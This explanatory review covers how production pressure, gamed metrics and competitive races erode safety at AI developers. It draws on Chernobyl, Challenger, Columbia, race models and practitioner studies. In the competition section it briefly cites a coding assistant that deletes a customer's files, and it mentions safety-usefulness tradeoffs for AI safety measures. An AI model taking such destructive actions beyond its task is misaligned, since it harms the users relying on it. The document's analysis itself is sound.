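# Organisational pressures on AI development teams: staffing, measured results and speed

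## Safety culture, production pressure and how AI developers decide

AI developers decide how many people work on safety, how much computing power those people get, how long to test a model before release, and who can stop a launch. They make these decisions while competing for customers, staff and investment. Production pressure is the pressure to deliver sooner or more cheaply, felt by the people who also have to keep the system safe. The idea is older than the AI industry and comes from studies of nuclear plants, ferries and spacecraft, where investigators often found that somebody had known about the fault for years and the organisation had carried on anyway.

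### The decisions inside an AI developer

A developer's safety team is the staff whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the harm a model could do. The team's size is a budget decision, and the team competes with product teams for people who could do either job. A safety lead whose boss is also responsible for the launch date is less free to object than one who reports to someone else.

The team needs compute, the computing power used to train, run and study models. A researcher may have to run a model many thousands of times, or train altered copies of it, to find out whether it misbehaves in rare situations. The same chips could be used to train the next model or serve paying customers, so someone senior has to decide how to divide them.

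Before releasing a model, staff run evaluations, which test what it can do or how it behaves. Much of this testing comes late because it requires a nearly finished model. If training overruns and the launch date doesn't change, the testing period is the easiest thing to shorten. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI development with past industrial disasters (AUC is a common score for how well a model classifies things). They write that when problems cause delays in high-tech work, managers habitually make up the time by cutting safety margins.

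Executives also choose the measures of success, such as user numbers, revenue, benchmark scores or user ratings, and promotions tend to depend on them. A developer may have published a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. It may also publish a system card with the model, describing the safety tests and their results (Google calls this a "model card"). Neither document determines who decides whether the results are good enough to release the model. Safety staff may be able to block a release, or they may only advise. Kroll and colleagues' warning signs for AI companies include objectives that reward releases and growth, and safety reviews without a veto.

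The board of directors sits above all this. In an ordinary company, it appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and can demand reports on safety. But directors meet only occasionally, and most of what they know about a model comes from the managers they are supposed to oversee.

### Safety culture after Chernobyl

An advisory group of nuclear safety experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) coined the phrase "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The phrase was already in wide use when the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) first defined it, as an "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues, as "an overriding priority", get "the attention warranted by their significance". Safety culture is thus the shared habits and priorities that decide whether safety comes first when it conflicts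 with schedule or cost. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) still uses nearly the same wording, taken from a 2016 IAEA standard that extends the definition beyond nuclear plants to radiation protection generally.

The advisory group divided safety culture into a framework, which managers must provide, and the way staff at all levels respond to it. The group expected any organisation that read such a definition to answer that it already did all this, so it listed tangible signs that an outsider could check. Several of these signs correspond to decisions that an AI developer makes.

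| Decision at an AI developer | What the IAEA expected of the nuclear industry in 1991 |
|---|---|
| Hiring | Enough experienced staff to do safety work without undue haste |
| Sharing out compute | Funding that gives safety staff the equipment and facilities they need |
| Launch date | A written policy that safety overrides production or project schedules if necessary |
| Success measures | Incentives tied to safety performance as well as output |
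| Sign-off | An independent internal unit that scrutinises safety and reports to senior management |
| Board | Safety as an important item at board meetings |

When the advisory group re-examined the Chernobyl accident in 1992, the IAEA had new information about the reactor. In 1983 staff at another Soviet plant, Ignalina in Lithuania, had discovered that inserting the control rods, which was meant to shut the reactor down, could under some conditions increase its power first. The chief design engineer told the other plants and said he would change the design, but he did not. Engineers apparently widely assumed that the dangerous conditions would never occur, but almost exactly those conditions occurred at Chernobyl in 1986. The group concluded that the accident "flowed from deficient safety culture" at the plant and among the designers and regulators, and that the Soviet regulator had been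 too weak to counter pressure for production.

### How work drifts toward an accident

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, wanted to know why competent people end up in positions like this. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) starts by observing that nobody follows instructions to the letter. Instructions leave gaps, which people fill with their own judgement while handling several tasks at once. Following the rules exactly disrupts work enough that civil servants use it as an alternative to striking.

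Rasmussen pictures the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. The firm goes bankrupt past the first, the workload is more than staff can bear past the second, and the work is no longer safe past the third. People inside the space constantly try small variations, which he compares to the random jostling of gas molecules.

Small day-to-day changes in working practice tend in one direction, because managers keep encouraging whatever costs less and workers keep finding whatever takes less effort. These daily pressures move practice away from the points where the firm runs out of money or the staff run out of energy. No daily pressure of similar strength acts at the safety limit, so over time practice moves toward that limit without anyone choosing it.

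People could stop if they saw the safety limit coming, but layered defences tend to hide it. Hazardous plants have several layers of defence, and when someone skips one, nothing happens because the others hold. How close one person is to disaster therefore depends on which layers other people have skipped, and nobody can see all of those choices. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, passenger numbers and the timetable, and each decision made sense from where they stood. An ordinary slip eventually triggers the accident. Rasmussen argues that if somebody had prevented that slip, another would very likely have triggered it later.

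On this model, adding a safety margin helps less than one would expect, because people adapt and use it up. Safety campaigns push in the other direction, but only while they continue. He puts most hope in finding where the limit lies, making it visible to the people doing the work, and letting them practise near it. The model is a way of interpreting accident reports (he cites Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl as well as Zeebrugge), and it gives no estimate of how often drift ends in disaster or how fast it happens.

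### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

Rasmussen's model accounts for the movement. In her 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan explained why people who work close to a danger often do not recognise it as one. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas leaked past a rubber seal, called an O-ring, in one of the booster rockets.

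Engineers had seen and documented O-ring erosion on earlier shuttle flights. The design did not allow for erosion, but with each safe return it seemed a little more normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning the gradual acceptance of a known departure from the rules because nothing has yet gone wrong. The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the contractor, Morton Thiokol, argued against flying in freezing weather, and managers overruled them.

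The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) recounts that the presidential commission on Challenger found NASA had reversed the burden of proof. NASA had required the contractor "to prove that it was not safe to launch", when it should have asked for proof that the launch was safe.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) reports Vaughan's view that the people who approved the launch were experienced and sincerely believed it was safe. Her account differs from the more comfortable explanation that managers weighed lives against money and chose money. The presidential commission put more weight on missing information, and thought the launch would very probably not have gone ahead if the people deciding had known all the facts. Better reporting would help if the facts did not reach the top, but if people had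 the facts and had learned to read them as harmless, they would mostly read further reports the same way.

### Columbia

Seventeen years later, on 1 February 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, again with seven people aboard, because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Losing foam violated the shuttle's design requirements, but it had happened on earlier flights. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem between flights rather than a danger to the crew.

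The board traced the causes of the accident back through a decade of budgets. Between 1993 and 2002 the shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell by 42 per cent, from 30,091 to 17,462. NASA's own employees on the programme fell from 3,781 to 1,718, and the headquarters group overseeing it shrank from 120 people to 12. The programme's budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power over the decade, and NASA moved some of the money to the International Space Station, which was over budget.

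In 1995 an advisory committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early spaceflight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended less oversight by NASA. The agency's own safety panel replied that this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton objecting that NASA was removing the system in which a government team and a contractor team checked each other's work. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle programme from headquarters, resigned over NASA's decision to move control back to the Johnson Space Center in Houston, where it had been before Challenger.

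Some of the cuts did no damage. An outside review in 1994 found that the early ones came mainly from efficiencies and consolidation. But by 2000, NASA's leaders had concluded that the cuts had gone too far, and they started hiring again.

This reduced workforce also had to meet a fixed date. The White House and Congress had in effect put NASA on probation. It had to show it could keep to schedule and budget, or risk ending up with a much smaller space station. The test was the launch of Node 2, a connecting module for the station, on 19 February 2004. The World Socialist Web Site (2003) reported the date and quoted the board's finding that managers "brushed aside" any suggestion that it would be hard to meet. The board called the requirement artificial and concluded that NASA's organisational culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". The schedule did not physically loosen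 the foam, and the board did not quantify how much it contributed to the accident.

The board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, said that every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while all the workers reported a lot of it (quoted in Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*).

After Challenger, NASA set up a headquarters safety office, as the commission had recommended, but did not give it the direct authority over safety work that the commission had asked for. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to that centre's director. According to a critique of the return to flight published on SpaceRef, reform fell short again after Columbia, when NASA's leaders concentrated on the 15 recommendations they had to meet before flying again and missed chances to deal with the behaviour that repeated inquiries had described.

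### When a measure becomes a target

Rasmussen remarks that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. Goodhart's law, in its popular form, holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical patterns in the money supply tended to break down once a central bank tried to use them for control.

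Tying a model's release to a safety test score can make the test misleading, even if nobody lies. Suppose a safety team tests its model on 100 harmful requests, and the model refuses 70. The model also refuses about 70 per cent of harmful requests that nobody on the team has seen, so the test is a fair guide. An executive then announces that the model will ship once it refuses 95 of the test requests. The team could improve the model's behaviour in general, which would raise both figures by one point a week and take 25 weeks. Or it could train the model on the particular requests it failed, which would add five points a week to the test score but only 0.2 points to the refusal of unseen requests. With a deadline, the team chooses the faster method. Five weeks later, the model refuses 95 per cent of the test requests but only 71 per cent of unseen ones, so the test overstates its refusal rate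 by 24 points.

Kroll and colleagues describe how risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test which showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

A measure can also be wrong from the start, without anyone gaming it. Kroll and colleagues cite a healthcare model that used patients' past costs as a stand-in for medical need. In the United States, less money is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill Black patients were. Its developers missed this bias even though they had been watching for bias.

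One partial defence is to make rewards for meeting a target conditional on safety, although someone still has to measure whether the safety conditions have been met. NASA's main shuttle contract of 1996 rewarded on-time launches, among other things, but the contractor had to pass a series of safety "gates" before it could earn any performance fee.

### Do these ideas carry over to AI?

Barkett and colleagues argue that four mechanisms from the accident literature also apply to AI companies. In their account, production pressure comes from competition between developers and between the United States and China. False assurance arises when a model passes its tests and causes no visible disaster after release, so the next model is held to a lower standard. Information doesn't pass reliably between safety teams, product teams and leadership. Outside oversight is weak because the companies write,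 run and enforce their own safety frameworks. They compare this weak oversight to the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, where Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw.

The paper's historical cases are all disasters, chosen because investigators documented them thoroughly. The authors acknowledge that such cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They also acknowledge that resignations of safety staff and rewritten safety frameworks fit both their theory and a company that is learning from experience, and that "consistency is not proof". To distinguish the two, they propose looking at what prompts policy changes, which should follow new information about safety if a company is learning and moves by competitors if deviance is becoming normal. Outsiders can check this against the published versions of the policies,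 though nobody had yet done so systematically when the paper was written.

Kroll and colleagues draw on much of the same history but are warier of safety culture as a remedy. An organisation that reads about safety culture may try to install it like an operating system, a mistake they credit the sociologist Susan Silbey with identifying. In their view, culture affects which actions seem legitimate, such as whether a junior pilot may overrule a senior one, but people still have to take those actions. A company can appoint an official critic, fill in every form and still ship the product if the critic has no independence and no influence over the decision. The nuclear industry is more hopeful. World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture* describes a model that organisations can use to set goals and measure their progress. The refusal test above suggests how a safety-culture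 score could go wrong.

Kroll and colleagues recommend deciding in advance. Large internet companies employ site reliability engineers, who keep services running, and give them an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. Once a service has used up its budget, delaying new launches becomes acceptable, even though delay costs money. Executives can usually override this, but companies deliberately make doing so difficult and require them to account for it afterwards. The arrangement works because management commits to it before any dispute starts, and because outages hurt the company's own business, which is not true of every harm an AI model can do.

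The most serious objection is that AI models differ from reactors and shuttles. An engineer can take out an O-ring and measure the erosion, but Barkett and colleagues concede that it is often unclear whether an odd result from an AI model is a warning or just how the model behaves. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, add that people dispute what counts as harm from AI, whereas everyone agrees that a crashed aeroplane is unsafe. They applied a hazard-analysis method from safety engineering to a model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a program that doses insulin, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The method's steps carried over, with adaptations for opaque models and uncertain capabilities. This is decent evidence that engineers can analyse AI hazards with existing safety methods, but it does not test whether AI companies drift the way NASA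 did.

The normalisation of deviance is also harder to apply to AI, because the concept requires a rule to deviate from. NASA had design requirements for its seals and foam, but AI has few agreed standards, and Barkett and colleagues point out that whatever the industry does then becomes the baseline. The clearest rules available are those developers have set for themselves in safety frameworks and public promises, which at least make it possible to see when a company has departed from them.

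### What each kind of evidence can bear

Most of what outsiders know about decisions inside AI companies comes from official inquiries, company documents, named witnesses and anonymous sources in the press.

An official inquiry can support the strongest conclusions, because it can compare documents with testimony from every level of an organisation. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary*, its 13 members had a staff of more than 120, reviewed over 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews. But an inquiry's findings depend on who supplies the facts. The first Chernobyl report by the IAEA's advisory group, in 1986, relied on Soviet experts and stated that the operators had broken a rule against running the reactor below a certain power. In 1992 the IAEA corrected the report, stating that no such rule had existed and that the claim had been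 based on what the Soviet experts said during a week of meetings.

Company documents are good evidence of what a company promised, when it made those promises, and what it reported about its own tests, but they are weaker evidence of what it did. For example, Soviet regulations already contained many of the requirements of a safety culture before Chernobyl, but nobody enforced them. Admissions that embarrass a company are more credible than its reassurances.

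Named witnesses risk their reputations if they mislead, and others can question them. But they may have a grievance or own shares in the company, and each saw only part of the company. If Gehman's investigators had spoken only to managers, they would have concluded that NASA had no schedule pressure.

An anonymous source may be the only person able to describe a decision that a company wants to keep private. Unlike the reporter, the reader doesn't know who the source is or how much they could have seen. A single anonymous account therefore supports only the claim that someone told a reporter that something happened. It can be stronger evidence when several sources independently agree, when a document supports it, or when the company responds without denying the central point.

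## Models and experiments on racing between developers

Barkett and colleagues trace production pressure in AI companies to competition. Competition can create a race in which each developer takes less care than it would like because it fears being beaten. For example, two companies might both prefer to test a new model for six months. If one tests for only three, it launches first and wins customers from the other, so the other cuts its testing to three months as well. Both then have roughly the same market share as before, but they test their models for half as long. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or mistaken about the danger.

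Economists and game theorists have studied races between developers mainly with mathematical models, and experiments with people are much rarer. A model shows what follows from its assumptions, which helps identify the facts that matter, but it is not evidence that any real company behaves as the model describes.

### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a capability at random, between zero and a maximum, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of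 0.7 runs a 30 per cent risk of disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

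A team without rivals would choose complete safety. In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can overtake by choosing just under 0.3, which gives it nearly a 30 per cent chance of success. It will do so because it gains nothing if the leader wins. To prevent this, the leader has to reduce its own safety to 0.2, where the second team could overtake only by dropping to zero and causing a certain disaster. The leader then wins, with an 80 per cent risk of disaster.

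Lower enmity lets the leader be more careful. At e = 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4 without being overtaken. The second team values the leader's success at half its own, so letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to it. Overtaking would mean a safety level of 0.2, which is worth the same, so the second team gains nothing by doing it. In general, with a lead of D and a leader's safety level of s, the second team gains by overtaking when s − D is greater than (1 − e)s. The leader's safety level is therefore D/e, up to a maximum of 1.

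Armstrong and colleagues compare this with races in which teams know less. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Maximum capability | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, because a team that knows nothing about its position sees that cutting safety would improve its chances only a little, and would make a disaster more likely if it was going to win anyway. The danger comes from close races when every team's capability is public, and from weak winners when each team knows only its own, since weak teams cut safety the most. A weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too, which is rare when capabilities vary widely. With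 less variation and less enmity, as in the table's last row, public information is safer than private.

Adding teams increases the danger when teams know no one's capability, including their own, and when they know everyone's. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger if capabilities vary widely, because the winner of a larger race is less likely to have low capability.

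These results depend on strong assumptions. The team with the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a race between closely matched teams. A team that comes second earns no profits, and its payoff depends only on how it values the winner's success. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and teams choose their safety levels once rather than adjusting them over the years in response to rivals.

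### Adding luck to the race

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that more information about rivals is often dangerous, which would weaken the case for making AI developers more open. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that this depends heavily on how much luck the race involves. In their model of two states developing a dangerous technology, a lead in performance raises the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. They call the strength of this effect decisiveness. As decisiveness increases without limit, the leader's safety level approaches D/e, as in the earlier model.

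Races in which luck matters more are usually safer, because cutting corners does less to improve a developer's chance of winning. In one plotted example, public information about rivals' capabilities becomes safer than private information once decisiveness, or how strongly a performance lead determines the winner, falls below 6. At 6, a lead of 0.2 gives a 77 per cent chance of winning. When luck matters this much, closely matched rivals who can see each other's capabilities have less reason to cut safety. The race becomes more dangerous if the loser can also cause a disaster, because each side's precautions then do less to protect it.

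The paper illustrates the effect of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The United States believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and built its own quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4, compared with its own 40. Such cases illustrate the model, but they were not chosen in a way that would test it.

### Spending a safety gain on speed

Better safety technology may not make a race safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains why, using a 2022 model by Trager, Emery-Xu and three co-authors. If a company is willing to accept a 10 per cent risk of disaster and a new technique halves its current model's risk to 5 per cent, it could keep that model and accept the lower risk. It could also gain an advantage over its rivals by building a more powerful model that brings the risk back to 10 per cent. Taking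 more risk when an activity becomes safer is called risk compensation, and competition strengthens this tendency.

In the model, risk compensation can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough. It can increase total risk only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation thinks this is very unlikely in practice. The breakthrough still reduces risk if companies are already so close to the limits of the technology that more performance would be prohibitively expensive. Companies that care little about safety are the most likely to be at that limit, so a small safety improvement may help most when the least careful companies are racing. This odd result depends on the safety technique not helping any company extend the limit.

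Cheaper compute raises a similar problem. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies developers that divide compute between performance and safety. Its "safety tax" is the extra cost of deploying a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. In the model, the odds of avoiding disaster are proportional to X^α × p^(−θ), where X is the compute used for safety and p is performance. Performance is proportional to the compute used for it, raised to the power β. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable.

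If a developer doubles its compute for both purposes, the odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, the factor is 0.71, so odds of four to one in favour of safety fall to about 2.8 to one. The system becomes more dangerous even though the developer has doubled its compute for safety. With θ below 1, the same doubling would have made the system safer.

The paper also finds that a large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete, which leaves it free to be careful. But subsidising a developer that is only slightly more safety-conscious than its rivals often reduces safety.

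### When unsafe development spreads by imitation

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than working out the best strategy. Some always take precautions, some never do, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's previous move. A developer that ignores precautions works s times as fast but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings.

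In a short race for a very large prize, developers earn more when all are safe than when all are unsafe if p is above 1 − 1/s, but safe behaviour spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When p is between the two thresholds, unsafe behaviour spreads even though developers would all earn more if all were safe.

Unsafe development can spread even when it carries a 60 per cent risk of a setback that wipes out a developer's earnings. In this example, winning the whole prize at the safe pace is worth 1 per month. Two safe developers tie and earn 0.5 each. Two unsafe developers also tie and finish 1.5 times as fast, but they keep their earnings only 40 per cent of the time, so they average 0.3 each. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize and earns 0.6 on average, while the safe one earns nothing.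 A developer that meets safe and unsafe opponents equally often averages 0.25 if it is safe and 0.45 if it is unsafe, so others copy the unsafe one.

Below a 33 per cent risk, unsafe development earns developers more on average, and Han and colleagues warn that regulating it could do harm. But they measure social welfare only by those average earnings. They report the same thresholds when racers share the damage from a setback, but they still leave out harm to people outside the race, so 33 per cent is not a level of risk that the public should accept. Safe developers do better in long races, where regular income matters more than the final prize.

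### An experiment with paid participants

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played a similar game. The researchers recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one other person. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice.

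Choosing Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and choosing Unsafe moved it one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The player whose company was further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round.

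Only winners, including those who tied, could suffer a setback, which would cost them everything they had earned in the race. The probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on their group. Even at the 90 per cent maximum, choosing Unsafe once could raise a player's expected earnings. If both players chose Safe for nine rounds, each would receive 59 units. If one of them instead chose Unsafe once, that player would win outright with a 10 per cent risk of setback, for an expected 99 units.

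After the first round, participants chose Unsafe in 64 per cent of decisions when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and in 56 per cent at both 60 and 90 per cent. Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that participants would choose Safe more often at 90 than at 60 per cent, and that people's willingness to gamble in a separate task would predict their choices in the race. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. After controlling for nationality and other characteristics, they found no significant effect of the maximum risk.

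The main findings come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. Among participants who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if their opponent had just played Unsafe. In a second analysis that accounted for some pairs being generally more unsafe than others, the ratio was about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Participants may well have copied their opponents, but differences between pairs could explain part of the pattern.

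The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. In a simpler analysis, which did not separate rounds by what the players had just done, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether competition itself made people less careful. The players also risked only a few pounds of their own money, whereas an unsafe AI model can harm people outside the company.

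Replacing the participants with language models doesn't fill these gaps. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) found that a model could recall the rules well but still lose track of the race or miscalculate what it stood to earn. Changing how a model had to give its answer could also change its later choices, even though the game was the same.

### When competition rewards safety

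Most race models assume that precautions reduce a developer's chance of winning. Jensen and colleagues note that the safety tax may be small or negative when only safe products sell, and that few people would buy a self-driving car that was not both safe and capable. Similarly, a business is unlikely to keep paying for a coding assistant that deletes its files, so a company that tests for this gains an advantage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also says that some design choices may improve both safety and performance, although others are likely to involve a trade-off.

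Coming first may also matter less than the models suggest. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises existing models for focusing on winner-takes-all races. Several AI companies can make money at once, and a company that expects to survive in second place has less reason to take risks. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this corresponds to lower enmity.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield accept that market forces, liability law and regulation give companies reasons to develop AI responsibly, but argue that these may not be enough. Customers can punish a fault only if they notice it. Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm, but it works poorly when victims can't trace the harm to a particular model, or when the damage exceeds the company's assets. Reputation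 has a similar limit, because a near miss that stays secret doesn't damage it. Competition is therefore most likely to improve safety where failures are frequent, visible and damaging to the customer. It gives much weaker protection against rare disasters or harm to people who never bought the product.

### When developers can hold back together

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield treat the remaining problem as one of cooperation. Developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, when they all gain a lot from cooperating, when a company that holds back alone loses little, and when a company that races ahead while others hold back gains little. They are also more likely to cooperate when they would all lose a lot if nobody did, for example if one company's accident would turn the public against the whole industry. The problem became practical in September 2026, when the heads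 of several AI companies supported a slowdown.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, two firms can change their speed at any time, while knowledge about safety advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, racing is not stable, because a firm does better by holding back even when its rival races. At intermediate levels, both racing and restraint are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

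Transparency makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, although it often increased the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. A firm that can develop a stronger model in secret is more tempted to abandon restraint, because it can build a lead before its rival reacts. Whether AI companies should reveal their progress therefore depends partly on whether their rivals could use that information to hold each other to an agreement, or only to see how close the race is.

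*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) examines a situation in which one firm can publicly warn of a hazard, but the warning may encourage its rival to pursue the technology. Rewarding firms for such warnings lowers the risk of an accident in some cases, but increasing the reward beyond a certain point raises the risk.

One company slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, according to Gan (2026) in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan models three companies advancing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they take 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1 per cent. If they still race but each must use a quarter of its compute for safety, the risk falls only to 53.6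 per cent.

These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a published scenario, and Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would devote half their compute to research. The model therefore can't confirm that competition is why real companies hurry, but it shows why an agreement on safety checks may leave the pace unchanged. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

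Agreements also need a way to deal with cheating. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models races in which developers can choose to sign a safety pledge, and only those who sign and then break it are penalised. This leads to good outcomes in all the short races modelled, whereas penalising every developer that takes risks can do harm. Some AI companies have instead written safety frameworks in which their restraint depends partly on what their rivals do.

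### The company as a single player

All these models treat a developer as one decision-maker with one set of aims. A real AI company contains executives who own shares, managers who have launch dates to meet, and safety staff who may have no power to stop a release. The models by Jensen and colleagues and by Gan include compute, but each company divides it in a single decision, so teams don't have to argue for compute and can't lose what managers had promised them.

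In race models, developers know how much safety they are giving up. A real company may not know this, because its working practices can gradually become less safe, as Rasmussen described, and its tests can overstate how safe an AI system is.

The usefulness lost to a precaution doesn't fully explain whether a company adopts it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats this loss as one important predictor of whether a safety measure is politically feasible, but possibly not the main one. Depending on whether someone powerful in the company supports it, a measure that barely reduces usefulness can fail and one that reduces it a lot can survive.

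A company can also race against a rival that it has misjudged. The United States hurried to build missiles because it overestimated the Soviet programme. A manager who wants an earlier launch has a motive to believe that a competitor is about to release something. Outsiders who see a company shorten its testing cannot tell from that alone whether it feared a real rival, believed a false rumour or ran out of money.

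## Studies of practitioners across many companies

Models of the AI race treat each company as a single decision-maker, so they cannot be used to explain how safety staff lose arguments with product managers. Researchers studying this have mostly interviewed people who do responsible AI work, the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety in AI products. A typical task is to test whether a model makes more mistakes about one group of people than another.

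### A review of 161 studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The researchers started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They read all the papers without using generative AI. Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants each. Surveys appeared in 28 papers, workshops in 26, and controlled experiments in only two.

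The evidence comes mostly from Western participants. Deng and colleagues count only nine papers out of 161 that included anyone from Asia. They give conflicting figures for American participation, 130 papers in one place and 38 per cent of studies in another. The imbalance between regions could affect the findings. In one comparison, American practitioners worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese practitioners expected it to narrow income gaps between regions.

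More than 120 of the papers mention that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Researchers usually keep employers anonymous and often find participants through personal contacts, so several papers may describe the same few firms. The reviewers are also insiders, since five of the nine work at Microsoft Research and all nine have published studies of this kind. Even so, different research teams have heard much the same account for six years, so it is unlikely that they all studied a few unusual employers.

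### How safety work loses staff and time

The staff shortage starts with hiring. Deng and colleagues report that even managers who do responsible AI work often put new posts into product and model development. Companies also assign software engineers and data scientists to core models first, which leaves few people with the skills to test for bias or work out why a model made a decision. Teams are especially short of designers and policy specialists, whose jobs are often insecure.

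Responsible AI staff have to work within budgets and deadlines set by the model's developers or a product team. If they receive a finished model two weeks before launch, they may have time to run a standard bias test, but not to find the cause of a bad result, collect better data and retrain the model. Practitioners in several studies said that short deadlines had limited them to superficial checks. Leaders often resisted when practitioners asked for work that would cost money or delay a launch.

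Some practitioners choose better-resourced work, which makes the staff shortage worse. Those who stay take on tasks outside their formal roles, and many papers link this to burnout. Practitioners also fear that their reviews are turning into box-ticking, because reviewers who lack the time to investigate a model can still fill in the form.

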